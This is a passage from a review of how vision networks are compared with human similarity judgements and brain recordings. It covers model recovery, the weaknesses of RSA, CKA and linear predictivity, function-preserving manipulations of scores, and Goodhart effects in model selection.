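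In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021) had already found the same levelling in brain data. They used RSA to compare nine convolutional networks with fMRI recordings of human IT cortex from 24 people who viewed 62 images. They reduced each layer to 100 principal components, gave each component a weight of zero or more, and then weighted the layers, always testing on people and images not used in the fitting. This procedure can stretch components but not mix them, so it is far less flexible than a full W. It still raised the share of explainable variance that the trained networks explained from 21% to 48%, which the paper gives as a 124% increase.

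Before the components were fitted, 8 of the 36 pairs of networks differed by more than the variation in how well people's recordings predicted one another, but no pair did after fitting. Before fitting, architectures that matched IT better before training also tended to match it better after training, with a correlation of 0.49, which suggested that architecture mattered. Fitting reduced this correlation to 0.07.

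Storrs and colleagues concluded that the networks' shared features, such as a deep hierarchy of local filters, matter more than their differences. That is plausible for nine convolutional networks that all learned to classify ImageNet. But they acknowledge that measurement noise adds to the apparent variation between people. This added variation makes it easier for two networks to count as equivalent.

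### Replacing people with a known network

When two models tie, they may be equally human-like, or the evaluation may be too weak to separate them. Real data can't show which is true, because nobody knows the right answer. Researchers can instead generate data from a known network and check whether the evaluation identifies that network, a test called model recovery.

In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) found that very different architectures predicted the V2, V4 and IT recordings in Brain-Score almost equally well, with a standard deviation of only about 0.02 in each area. They then replaced the neurons with 3,000 noise-free units from one layer of a known network and scored six candidate models against them. One candidate always had the same architecture as the known network, in most cases with different starting weights.

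Even so, linear regression gave the wrong architecture the highest score for several layers of three networks. For some layers of ResNet-18, the best match was CORnet-S, which has recurrent connections that ResNet-18 lacks. A neuroscientist with only these scores would have been wrong about how the network was wired. CKA scored the correct architecture highest every time, though sometimes by a narrow margin. The margins grew when Han and colleagues included all of the target's units.

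They found it harder to identify the broad type of architecture when the exact one was not among the candidates. They compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three targets, and the two groups' scores overlapped in almost all layers. When the target was ResNet-34, a convolutional network, the group averages did not differ significantly in seven layers under CKA and six under regression. The regression scores may also be close to their limit, since AlexNet predicted the monkey recordings about as well as it predicted another AlexNet with different starting weights.

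Human judgements are far noisier than network activations, so Avitan and Golan built realistic noise into their test. They fitted each of 20 networks to about 4.5 million THINGS judgements. Each fitted network represented the hypothesis that people's choices come from its reweighted features. They set each network's temperature so that its answers varied as much as people's, using the 67.8% noise ceiling as the target.

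One fitted network, the source, then generated one answer for each triplet in a new random set. Avitan and Golan used some of these answers to fit a new W from scratch for each of the 20 original networks, including the source. They scored the networks on triplets of other images and counted a success if the source ranked first. Each network was the source for 30 random samples at each of 18 sample sizes, which gave 600 simulations per size.

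Guessing would identify the source network 5% of the time. With a few thousand training triplets, the evaluation identified it less than 20% of the time. The rate was still below 50% at 100,000 triplets, and had levelled off below 80% at 4.2 million. A rate near 80% is enough to rule out many candidates, but even with a dataset about the size of THINGS and the source among the candidates, the wrong network came first in more than one simulation in five.

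Four of the 20 networks had an average rank worse than second on their own answers. CLIP's ResNet-50 repeatedly came first on answers that other networks had produced. It also comes first among the 20 on the real human judgements after full fitting, by the 0.3 points mentioned above. Because it often wins when it shouldn't, that first place is weak evidence that people's representations resemble CLIP's more than the runner-up's.

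Unequal numbers of parameters could have explained this, because a wider layer gets a larger W. Avitan and Golan therefore reduced every network to 500 principal components, so that each W had 250,000 entries, but recovery did not improve.

They also checked whether the winner at least had the same type of training objective as the source. They added ten networks, most of them trained on images and text, and grouped all 30 by objective. With 4.2 million triplets, the winner's type of objective matched the source's in 73.7% of simulations. Its type of architecture, convolutional or transformer, matched in 70.3%, but guessing between two types would be right roughly half the time.

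Recovery of individual networks levelled off near 70% in this larger set, and finding the right network also means finding the right objective. So when the wrong network won, it usually seems to have had the wrong type of objective too. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses a fitted ranking to recommend an objective, but less of a problem for Muttenthaler and colleagues' evidence that objectives matter more than architectures, because their controlled comparisons used zero-shot scores.

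### Why the wrong network wins

Avitan and Golan compared the distances between the 1,854 THINGS images in each network before and after fitting. Before fitting, the distances in different networks typically correlated at 0.2 to 0.5. Fitting moved every network toward VICE, a map of the objects derived directly from human choices, which made the networks more alike.

Fitting changed some networks much more than others. The shift, measured as one minus the correlation between a network's distances before and after fitting, was 0.17 for CLIP's ResNet-50 and 0.62 for Inception-ResNet-v2. In a regression on 11,400 comparisons between a source and a rival, the source had a smaller lead in accuracy, or none, if fitting had shifted it a lot, and a larger lead if fitting had shifted the rival a lot.

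A likely explanation is that all the simulated answers resemble human answers, because every source had been fitted to people. A network that starts close to people needs only a small adjustment to predict these answers, while one that starts far away must relearn a large transformation from noisy data, even when the answers are its own. The penalty that pulls W toward the identity may add to the closer network's advantage. Avitan and Golan report that their penalty and the usual one gave equivalent accuracy on human data, but equally accurate penalties can still rank different networks first.

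The regression also linked poor recovery to a high effective dimensionality in the fitted source,

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal component. This equals 10 if ten components share the variance equally. It was about 16 for CLIP's ResNet-50 after fitting and 218 for EfficientNet-B7, one of the networks that often lost on its own answers. Estimating more dimensions from the same data is harder, so the link makes sense. But a different measure of dimensionality had no significant effect, whereas the effects of the shift held up with either measure. With only 20 networks, neither association can establish a cause.

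### Stricter metrics and their limits

Allowing less fitting improves recovery but lowers accuracy on human data. Avitan and Golan found this when they repeated their simulations with zero-shot evaluation, a diagonal W, a W with few columns and a full W. A researcher who chooses the method with the highest accuracy will therefore tend to choose the one that is worst at identifying the source.

Zero-shot evaluation recovered the source network better, but the simulations gave the source and the candidates the same flexibility, so an unmodified network produced the answers in the zero-shot version. That test is fair only if some network's unmodified similarities match people's. If people weight a network's features differently than the network does, as in the example of the mouse and the truck, zero-shot evaluation could reject the right network.

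*Measuring the Measures*, which compared 35 vision models with each other on ImageNet photographs, also found that flexibility makes models harder to separate. *Measuring the Measures* divides the models into six families by architecture and use of labels, and calculates how far apart each metric puts them:

d′ = (mean similarity within families − mean similarity between families) / √[ (variance within + variance between) / 2 ].

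| Metric | d′ | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 | 0.93 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 | 0.90 |
| Procrustes | 3.18 | 0.90 |
| Linear predictivity | 2.33 | 0.81 |

The last column is the probability that a random pair of models from one family gets a higher similarity than a random pair from two families. Linear predictivity is clearly the weakest, though its d′ is above 2, which conventionally counts as strong separation. RSA had an even larger lead on a third measure, the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when models are much closer to their own family than to another. RSA scored 0.56 and linear predictivity scored 0.13.

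These figures are a reason to prefer RSA for sorting models into families. They are less informative about human-likeness, because network activations contain no noise and the families differ in obvious ways.

### Ties in brain recordings

Höfling and colleagues score the 47 models in their fMRI benchmark separately in 19 regions of visual cortex. To decide which models are effectively tied in a region, they take the model with the highest average score and recalculate its average many times, each time drawing ten participants at random from the study's ten, allowing repeats. This gives a 95% confidence interval, and any model whose own average falls inside it counts as equivalent to the leader.

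Most regions had several equivalent top models. The best overall included the V-JEPA 2 video models, two versions of CLIP, and VGGT, a transformer trained to reconstruct three-dimensional scenes. These models differ in training data, objective and architecture, so it is hard to tell from the scores which of those differences makes a model brain-like.

The rule probably produces some ties that a more sensitive test would break, because it doesn't account for the same ten people supplying both models' scores. Suppose the leader scores between 0.10 and 0.30 depending on the participant, and a rival scores 0.01 less for each one. The rival's average would fall well inside the interval, even though it scored lower for all ten participants. On the other hand, the rule resamples only the people, not the 102 test clips, so it leaves out the uncertainty about whether the same model would win on other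 clips.

Some gaps between models are also too large to dismiss. In V3A, a region on the upper side of visual cortex, the best V-JEPA 2 model reached 85% of the RSA score between two people's brains, and CLIP's ResNet-50 reached 41%. The order reversed in LO2, further to the side, where CLIP led by 47% to 34%, and a single overall ranking does not show this.

Under linear predictivity, the best models reached or passed the brain-to-brain level in almost all regions. Höfling and colleagues calculated that level by using one person's recordings to predict another's. Passing it does not make a model more brain-like than another brain, because a single person's recordings are noisy and a network's activations are not. When they predicted each person from the average of the other nine, the level was substantially higher, and they suggest that this may be a more meaningful target. With RSA, they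 saw no similar sign that models had reached the limit.

Equal scores can also hide differences between models. In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) examined which parts of a brain response a model predicts. They used fMRI recordings from V1 to V4 of eight people who saw the same 515 photographs. From repeated viewings, they identified the patterns of activity that one half of a person's data reliably predicts in the other half. The top three patterns carry 88.6% of the total weight.

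For each pattern, written as a vector u of length 1, the coverage is

‖Qᵀu‖²,

where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the responses a model's predictions can produce. Coverage is 1 if the predictions can fully reproduce the pattern and 0 if they miss it. Another person's brain covered 96% of the leading pattern on average, and 87% of the top ten when Nakamura and colleagues weighted them by reliability. In some cases, a trained network and an untrained network with the same architecture had similar predictive accuracy but covered these patterns differently. The accuracy score missed a difference that coverage revealed, although the study covers only four architectures and no higher visual areas.

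### The case for fitting

There are good reasons for fitting despite its drawbacks. Avitan and Golan themselves doubt that any network would match people completely without adjustment, even if it processed images similarly. ImageNet, for example, has no category for people or faces, which matter a great deal to human vision. A network trained on it could learn many of the right features but weight them wrongly.

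Another reason, Storrs and colleagues point out, is that brain recordings capture some features more strongly than others, so even a perfect model of IT might not match the recorded proportions. They recommend unfitted scores for studying which training or architecture produces a human-like mix of features. Fitted scores are more useful for finding out how complex the features in a brain area are.

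The fitted transformations also capture something general about human judgement. Muttenthaler and colleagues learned W from THINGS triplets, and it improved the match on held-out THINGS images and on both multi-arrangement datasets, which involved other people, other images and a different task. This is strong evidence that W does more than memorise the triplets, but it does not solve the identification problem, because W can generalise well for several networks at once.

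Differences between individuals also justify some flexibility in the mapping. Neurons in two animals of the same species do not correspond one to one, so a test that required such a match would reject a second animal as well as a model. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) proposes finding the strictest class of mappings that still accurately predicts one animal's responses from another's, then applying it in both directions between the model and the brain. This gives a principled limit on how flexible the mapping can be for brain data. The argument for flexibility is weaker for the pooled THINGS judgements, because a single W is used for thousands of participants and cannot adapt to any one of them.

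The recovery rates in the simulations also depend on which networks are candidates. Adding ten networks lowered the rate, and a set of very dissimilar networks would probably raise it. Avitan and Golan tested only the odd-one-out task, and they caution that they cannot tell from these results how severe the problem is for brain recordings, which are continuous and have many dimensions.

More fundamentally, their simulations always included the right answer among the candidates, whereas no existing network is an exact model of a person. They call success on such a closed set necessary but not sufficient. If people rely on features that none of the candidates has, the top score will go to whichever network best approximates people's choices after fitting. The simulations cannot show how often that network's own representations would also be the most like people's.

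## Can a score be changed without changing what the model does?

A network's score on RSA, CKA or zero-shot odd-one-out accuracy can change a lot while all its outputs stay the same, because these scores depend on how a layer arranges the stimuli, and many arrangements lead to the same outputs. A network can also lose an ability while its score barely changes.

### Stretching a layer and undoing the stretch

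Multiplying a layer's activations by an invertible matrix A and the next layer's weights by its inverse leaves a network's computation unchanged, as the first section explained. In most image classifiers, a matrix of output weights V turns the last hidden layer's vector x into one number per category. With both changes, the output is

(VA⁻¹)(Ax) = Vx,

so the network gives the same answer, with the same confidence, to every possible image.

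The distances inside the layer do change. Suppose the layer has two features and represents three images as a = (0, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (2, 0). If A stretches the second feature tenfold, b moves to (0, 10) and a and c don't move.

| Pair | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1 | 10 |
| a and c | 2 | 2 |
| b and c | 2.2 | 10.2 |

Before the stretch, a and b are the closest pair, so c is the odd one out. Afterwards, a and c are closest, so b is the odd one out. Odd-one-out studies usually measure similarity by cosine, which is undefined here because a lies at the origin and has no direction. But if the images start at a = (2, 1), b = (10, 1) and c = (1, 2), the same stretch also switches the cosine choice from c to b.

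If people's judgements happened to match the original layout of the three points exactly, the scores would change as follows.

| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Odd one out (Euclidean distance) | matches people | differs from people |
| RSA (Euclidean distance, Pearson's correlation) | 1.00 | −0.32 |
| Linear CKA | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Linear predictivity, no penalty | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A regression cancels the stretch by dividing the second feature's weight by ten, so its predictions stay the same, even for new stimuli. Even without a penalty, this holds exactly only if there are enough training stimuli to determine the weights. With more units than stimuli, many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly. Software normally picks the smallest weights, and that choice depends on the scale of each unit.

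Stretching a feature doesn't require a new layer. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs unchanged. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by ten makes its activation ten times larger, and dividing its outgoing weights by ten keeps the network's output the same. Applying a matrix that also mixes units requires a linear layer, either added or already in the network.

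A developer who wanted a higher score could use linear probing to find a good A. If the fitted matrix W is invertible, the developer can multiply the layer by W and the output weights by its inverse. A zero-shot test that uses the same similarity measure will then give the probed score. This would raise the zero-shot accuracy of the five best models in Avitan and Golan's comparison from 42–50% to about 61% without changing any of their classifications, so any of the five could lead a zero-shot ranking. The gain would carry over to new images to the extent that W does, and Muttenthaler and colleagues found that W generalises well.

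None of the three published manipulations described below was aimed at changing a model's score against human similarity judgements. Two compare networks with other networks, and one compares synthetic data with recordings from monkeys. The case that such a score can be manipulated therefore rests on the algebra and on the results of linear probing.

The algebra does not apply to the final layer of CLIP and similar image/text models, though earlier layers can still be manipulated. These models classify an image by the cosines between its vector and the vectors of several captions. Stretching the image vectors changes those cosines. Adjusting the caption vectors to compensate would preserve the dot products but not the lengths, so the cosines would still change. Rotations and uniform scaling can be applied without changing the classifications, but they also leave all the scores in the table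 unchanged.

### Units that the output ignores

A network can also contain units that respond to the stimuli but have no effect on the output. In the example, suppose a third unit has an activation of 10 for b and 0 for a and c, and an output weight of zero. Images a and b are now about 10 apart, while a and c are still 2 apart, so b becomes the odd one out.

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, worked out how far such changes can go in networks with one hidden layer. They catalogued ways to alter the weights without altering the function, and proved that every one of them affects the representations through just three operations, namely adding features, duplicating features and rescaling them. The effect on a similarity matrix is easy to follow because the matrix is a sum over units,

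K = v₁v₁ᵀ + v₂v₂ᵀ + … ,

where vⱼ lists the activations of unit j for all stimuli. Rescaling or duplicating a unit changes the weight of its term, and an added unit brings a new term.

Theiss and colleagues demonstrated this on XOR, a tiny problem in which the network must respond when exactly one of two inputs is on. Networks with two hidden units learned six solutions, which fell into two families. Both families solve the task, but they compute different functions, and their similarity matrices are nearly uncorrelated. They then took a solution from one family, added a unit with no outgoing weight, duplicated that unit and rescaled both copies. The function stayed exactly the same, but the similarity matrix moved close to that of the other family. So an engineer could make one network's similarity matrix resemble another's by adding units that don't affect its output.

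Linear predictivity does not protect against this kind of padding. The regression can use any unit in the layer, including units the network doesn't use, so adding unused units that predict a brain area will raise the score.

Theiss, Fausten and Wichmann (2026), in *Representation can dissociate from function and behaviour in task-optimised vision networks*, report that representation and function can also vary separately in vision networks, whose tasks are very different from XOR. The result does not depend on nonlinear units either. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, found that two-layer linear networks can be alike in function but different in representation, or the reverse.

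### One point in ten thousand

CKA can collapse even if almost every point stays in place. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved a theorem about moving part of a set of representations. Take n representations with a mean of zero. Leave a fraction ρ of them where they are and move all the others by a distance c in the same direction. As c grows, the linear CKA between the original set and the altered one approaches

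[ρ / (1 − ρ)] · [‖m‖² / average of ‖x‖²] · √d.

Here m is the mean of the points that stayed, and d is the effective number of dimensions of the original set. When the move is large enough, the altered similarity matrix shows mostly which points moved, and CKA measures how well the split between moved and unmoved points matches the original structure.

The most extreme case is a single outlier. After centring, moving one point away from the rest has the same effect as moving the rest away from it, so ρ is 1/n. With 10,000 representations, the first factor is 1/9,999, or about 0.0001. If the outlier's squared length was originally average, the second factor is 1, and with 100 effective dimensions the third is 10. CKA therefore approaches 0.001 even though the two sets differ in only one of their 10,000 points.

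The outlier has to move a long way, though. In this example, if the 100 dimensions have equal variance, CKA is still about 0.1 when the outlier is 100 times as far out as a typical point. Davari and colleagues also had to move one image's representation relatively far to lower CKA in a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories.

When the researchers moved a whole category, a much smaller shift was enough to change the score. They took the last hidden layer's representations of 10,000 training images, found the boundaries that best separate the categories, and moved one category in a direction that crosses none of those boundaries. CKA between the original and altered representations quickly fell to 0, although a single linear classifier could still sort both sets with more than 90% accuracy.

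Such a move may have no effect on the rest of the network. If the next layer's weight vectors are all perpendicular to the direction of the move, that layer receives exactly the same input as before.

### Training a network to draw pictures

Davari and colleagues also trained networks to produce whatever CKA values they chose. Researchers often summarise a network with a CKA map, a grid in which each cell holds the CKA between two of its layers. In a normal map, neighbouring layers are similar and distant layers are not. Davari and colleagues started with a network that classified 85.9% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, picked a target map and trained the network further to minimise

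(difference from the original outputs) + λ · (difference from the target map).

The training procedure lowered the weight λ whenever validation accuracy dropped by more than a set tolerance. Otherwise it raised λ, which pushed the network closer to the target.

The researchers drew a Christmas tree, a goblin, a carrot, a bow and arrow, and a sword as targets for the network's maps. The resulting maps closely resembled all five drawings, with accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%. The researchers could also make all the layers look alike (85.5% accuracy) or as different as possible (85.4%). With a nonlinear version of CKA, the largest drop in accuracy was 1.6 points, when they minimised the similarity between layers.

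Earlier studies had concluded from such maps, for example, that very wide networks have a block of nearly identical late layers. Davari and colleagues took ResNet-34 networks with two, four and five times the normal width and trained each to reproduce the map of the normal-width network. The blocks disappeared from their maps, while accuracy went from 93.7–93.9% to 93.2–94.1%. CKA's upward bias with few stimuli cannot explain these results, because the maps used an unbiased estimator.

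In the network with the uniformly similar layers, training had produced the same kind of change that the theorem uses. In the last hidden layer, the representations of a group of images from one category had moved away from all the rest, although the training objective did not require this.

This evidence is slightly weaker than the matrix argument, because two networks that are both right about 85% of the time can make different mistakes. The first term of the objective keeps the outputs close to the originals, but only the matrix trick guarantees identical outputs.

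Davari and colleagues say they don't mean to cast doubt on linear CKA or on recent work that uses it, since many applications may never encounter some of these transformations. They urge particular caution when nobody knows or controls how a model was produced, as with downloaded pretrained models. Rankings of human-likeness consist largely of such models. Their training recipes differ in many ways that could affect a layer's geometry without affecting what the layer is good for, though this is no reason to suspect that anyone tampered with the models.

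Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, lowered CKA in a different way, by inserting a linear layer between two halves of a trained network. The layer at first passed activations on unchanged. They then trained only this layer, rewarding accurate classification and penalizing CKA between the layer's input and output. CKA fell below 0.7, while accuracy stayed essentially the same.

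They also used inserted layers to connect separately trained networks. The average CKA between one ResNet's converted activations and the other's activations was 0.92. By CKA, then, a network can be less similar to a slightly altered copy of itself than to a network with different starting weights. The second half of the network stayed fixed, with nothing added to compensate for the change, so it must tolerate considerable variation in the geometry of its inputs. In another experiment, CKA fell as the connected network got better at its task.

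### High scores from random numbers

The manipulations so far mostly lower a score, but a developer who wants to climb a ranking needs to raise it. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) raised a score without using a model. They filled a table with random numbers, in the same format as a set of neural recordings, and adjusted the numbers step by step until the score was close to its maximum. The recordings came from five studies of monkeys and covered several brain areas and tasks.

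At each step, the researchers checked how well a simple classifier could recover what the animal was seeing or doing from the synthetic data. In one task, a monkey had to attend to either the colour or the motion of a field of dots. Real recordings from the frontal eye field, an area involved in directing gaze, show which one the monkey was attending to. The classifier recovered this less well from synthetic data with a CKA near 1 than from the real recordings. The same was true when the similarity score was unpenalised regression, or some versions of regression with a penalty and held-out conditions.

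The threshold separating good scores from bad ones varied with the metric and the dataset. For recordings from prefrontal cortex during a similar task, the score at which the synthetic data carried most of the information ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 across metrics. For a score based on the Procrustes distance, 0.5 was enough with the prefrontal data, but the frontal eye field data required more than 0.8.

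The experiment shows that a score near 1 does not guarantee a match in the information that matters for a task. It does not show how often real networks reach high scores without such a match, because it used a table of numbers that could take any values, whereas a network has to compute its activations from images, using the same weights for every image.

### Losing an ability without losing the score

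Cloos and colleagues also explain why CKA misses so much. Suppose someone replaces the k-th principal component of a dataset with noise of the same variance. With λᵢ as the variance of component i, the CKA between the original and the altered data is about

1 − λₖ² / Σλᵢ².

CKA squares the variances, so small components barely affect the score. If one component has 90% of the variance and another has 10%, replacing the smaller one with noise lowers CKA only to 0.99. The normalised Bures similarity, which is closely related to the Procrustes distance, does not square the variances and falls to 0.90.

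The effect grows when an ability depends on many small components. Imagine a layer with one component of variance 50 and fifty components of variance 1. Deleting all fifty small ones removes half the total variance, but CKA with the original layer is still

√(50² / (50² + 50 · 1²)) ≈ 0.99.

If the large component separated animals from vehicles and the small ones separated one breed of dog from another, the layer would have lost all the distinctions between breeds and kept a nearly perfect score. The normalised Bures similarity, by contrast, would be 0.71.

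In *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) removed the low-variance principal components from the representations of trained networks and tested how accurately a simple classifier performed on what remained. According to Davari and colleagues, the classifier's accuracy dropped significantly, but CKA did not detect the loss. The Procrustes distance was more robust.

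In another example, Davari and colleagues compared the early layers of three networks: one trained normally on CIFAR-10, one trained to memorise random labels for the same images, and one left untrained. The layers had high CKA values, but their filters looked completely different, and they were not equally useful when tested with a simple classifier.

This failure may matter more for human-likeness rankings than deliberate manipulation does, because it can happen without ill intent and affects the small differences that separate strong models.

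### Gaps that nobody engineered

Ordinary training can produce similar mismatches between what a network computes and how its representations look. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks on tasks with a known correct computation. In the simplest case, a small network received 32 on/off inputs and had to report an easy feature, whether one particular input was on, and a hard feature, whether an odd number of four other inputs were on.

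The trained networks computed both features perfectly on new data, so the two features mattered equally to the output. But Lampinen and colleagues found that the easy feature explained far more of the variance in the last hidden layer than the hard one. In a plot of the two largest principal components, the representations formed two clusters that depended only on the easy feature, and the hard one was barely visible. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had fully learned it, especially while the network was learning the hard one.

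Training the network on the hard feature first only narrowed the gap. Part of the remaining gap arises because a network can build a hard feature from simpler pieces in several ways. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of the four relevant inputs, the gap disappeared. They found broadly similar biases in larger image and language networks, although some combinations of architecture, task and training method weakened or reversed them.

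Learning history can therefore affect a similarity score even when it has no effect on the answers. Consider three invented networks with uncorrelated features.

| Network | Share of variance, easy feature | Share of variance, hard feature | CKA with network P |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 10% | 1.00 |
| Q | 50% | 50% | 0.78 |
| R | 100% | none | 0.99 |

Networks P and Q compute two features, one easy and one hard, equally well. Network R cannot compute the hard feature, but CKA ranks R as a better match for P than Q is. If P were a brain area, a researcher relying on CKA would wrongly choose R over Q as the model of it.

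A 2026 paper by Dan Yamins and Aran Nayebi, *Contravariance Theory*, shows how large the mismatch can get. Take two uncorrelated features with equal variance. One network has M copies of the first feature and one copy of the second, and the other network has the reverse. Both divide the output weight of the repeated feature among its copies, so they compute exactly the same function. Their CKA is

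2M / (M² + 1),

which is 0.6 for three copies and 0.2 for ten, and approaches 0 as M grows. RSA falls too when only one network has extra copies, to a limit below 1 that depends on the features. Linear regression is unaffected, since either network can predict the other perfectly.

This proof is about possible networks and doesn't measure how unevenly real networks duplicate their features. But wide networks have more room for duplicates, and Theiss and colleagues show that the range of possible geometries for the same function grows with the number of surplus units.

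Brain recordings can create the same problem. Neurons with similar responses often lie close together, so an array of electrodes in one place records many near-copies of a few features and misses others. *Contravariance Theory* gives the example of a brain area with K patches whose similarity patterns are unrelated and equally strong. Recordings from one patch would have an RSA score of 1/√K with the whole area, or 0.5 for four patches. Adding electrodes in the same patch would make that score more precise but would not raise it. Models that emphasise the features of the sampled patch would rank too high.

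### Can researchers remove the irrelevant part?

However, training favors some geometries over others. Many networks learn with weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. If a ReLU unit has incoming and outgoing weights of 1, its penalty is 2. A tenfold stretch changes those weights to 10 and 0.1 and raises the penalty to 100.01, so further training with weight decay would tend to undo the stretch. Theiss and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, choosing the smallest weights or the smallest activations leaves only one possible similarity matrix for a given function. In that matrix, each feature counts according to its contribution to the output. Braun and colleagues similarly found that representations in their linear networks must fit the task if the network is to withstand noise in its weights.

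These results make a trained network's geometry more meaningful than the matrix trick alone suggests. But different models still aren't directly comparable, because developers use different penalties and stop training at different points. Lampinen and colleagues' networks were also trained by ordinary methods, and equally important features still took up very unequal amounts of space in them.

*Contravariance Theory* proposes correcting the scores directly. It splits a layer's similarity matrix into a core, made of the features the network needs for its task, and a remainder from redundant units. The correction discards the remainder, merges duplicates and recalculates RSA or CKA from the core. The simpler of its two versions gives every essential feature the same weight,

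K = (1/m) Σ fⱼfⱼᵀ / ‖fⱼ‖²,

where m is the number of essential features and fⱼ lists the activations of feature j for all stimuli. Stretching a feature no longer matters, because the formula divides by its length. In the duplication example, both networks end up with one copy of each feature, and the corrected CKA is 1.

The other version weights each feature by the product of its size and the strength of its outgoing weights. A tenfold stretch multiplies the size by ten and divides the strength of the outgoing weights by ten, so the product is unchanged. This version keeps some information about how much the network relies on each feature.

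Yamins and Nayebi prove that if two networks are the same up to a linear map in two neighbouring layers, their corrected scores are perfect, and that nearly matching networks get nearly perfect scores with the equal-weight version. The proof requires a task hard enough to make the networks use their units, and networks whose essential features can be identified uniquely. They argue that such uniqueness is normal but leave empirical tests to future work.

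The correction is hard to apply to human-likeness rankings. Real networks are more likely to contain near-copies than exact copies, and the equal-weight version would count two slightly different copies as two full features. The correction also depends on individual units having a special status, which they get from the nonlinear step that follows them. According to the paper's analysis, units in the main pathway that carries information between a transformer's layers lack this status, and many rankings use representations from the end of that pathway.

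Human similarity judgements have no units or outgoing weights, so researchers could correct only the model. Equal weights may be the wrong choice, because people clearly give some differences between objects more weight than others. If a model happened to weight its features as people do, the correction would erase that similarity. For brain recordings, nobody knows the outgoing weights, and no correction can restore a group of neurons that the electrodes missed.

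The theory predicts that, among networks that perform a hard task well, linear predictivity will track behaviour better than uncorrected RSA or CKA. Bo and colleagues found the opposite, but Yamins and Nayebi attribute this to the untrained and weak networks in that comparison, to which their theory does not apply. Researchers could test the prediction by repeating the analysis on existing models, using only those that are well trained.

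## What happens when models are selected or trained for their score?

When developers select or train models for a high human-likeness score, the score usually rises more than the qualities it is meant to measure. Researchers call this the Goodhart effect, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

The mildest way to use a score is to compare finished models and keep the one that scores highest. A developer can also search by training new models with different architectures, data or settings and keeping those that score highest. The most direct way is to train on the score itself, adjusting a model's weights to raise it. Training on the score offers the most ways to raise it without making the model more human-like, but also the best chance of real improvement.

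### Picking the best of 100 models

Suppose a developer wants the model whose representations are most human-like overall, but can measure only one score. Let S be a model's score and T its value on the target the developer cares about, both in standard deviations above the average model. If S and T are jointly normal with correlation r, then

T = rS + √(1 − r²) · e,

where e is a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that has nothing to do with S. Picking a model by its score does not favour any particular value of e, so on average e contributes nothing, and

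expected T of the winner = r · (expected S of the winner).

The highest of 100 independent normal values lies on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner is expected to be 2.5r standard deviations above average on the target. If r = 0.2, about the average correlation that Ahlert and colleagues found between Brain-Score's metrics, the expected gain is 0.5 standard deviations, compared with 2.5 for a developer who could measure the target directly. The winner would also have about a 30% chance of being worse than the average model on the target.

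| Number of models | Winner's score | Winner's target value, r = 0.2 | Winner's target value, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 0.8 | 3.1 |

Scoring more models helps surprisingly little. Choosing the best of ten models by a good score gives a better model than choosing the best of ten thousand by a poor one.

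Under these assumptions, selection is inefficient but not harmful, because any positive correlation gives some expected gain. Real rankings break these assumptions in several ways. For example, the models are not independent. A hundred models that include many variants of the same few networks offer less choice than a hundred unrelated ones, so the top model usually scores less than 2.5 standard deviations above the mean.

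The correlation also tends to be lower among the best models than in the whole set. If a developer considers only high-scoring models, whose scores have k times the original standard deviation, the correlation becomes

r′ = rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²).

A correlation of 0.6 across all models falls to about 0.22 among models whose scores vary 30% as much. A strong correlation between score and target in a study that includes untrained or weak networks can therefore be of little use for choosing among the top-scoring models.

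Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, showed people visualisations of a feature inside a vision model and asked them to predict where it would respond in a new image. Models' agreement with people on fine-grained similarity was uniformly high and did not predict how interpretable their features were. Agreement on coarse, semantic similarity was a better predictor. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) reports the same pattern and attributes it to whether a model organises its features around the same broad categories as people. The narrow range of fine-grained scores may also help explain the pattern, because noise can easily hide a relation when scores hardly vary.

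### Rare errors and direct optimisation

Extreme errors are very rare under a normal distribution. If they are more common, the top score may be mostly error. For example, suppose 100 models have scores that exactly equal their target values, except that a software bug adds 10 standard deviations to the score of one random model. That model almost always ranks first, although its expected target value is only average.

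The correlation between score and target in this set is still about 0.7. The formula for normal variables predicts a gain of 1.8 standard deviations, but the actual expected gain is zero. When errors have heavy tails, scoring more models makes the problem worse because a larger set is more likely to contain a huge error. If the target has the heavier tail, the problem largely disappears because the highest scores then mostly come from models with exceptionally high target values.

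Direct optimisation can break the link between score and target even without rare errors. Suppose the score is T + b, where T is the target and b depends on something irrelevant, such as how much a layer stretches certain features. If b is nearly the same in all existing models, score and target will correlate almost perfectly. But a training procedure that rewards the score will change b if that is easier than improving T. The correlation comes from models that weren't trained for the score, so it doesn't show whether score and target will still correlate in models that are. In an extreme example, Cloos and colleagues optimised random tables until the tables matched neural recordings.

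### From a search tool to leaderboards

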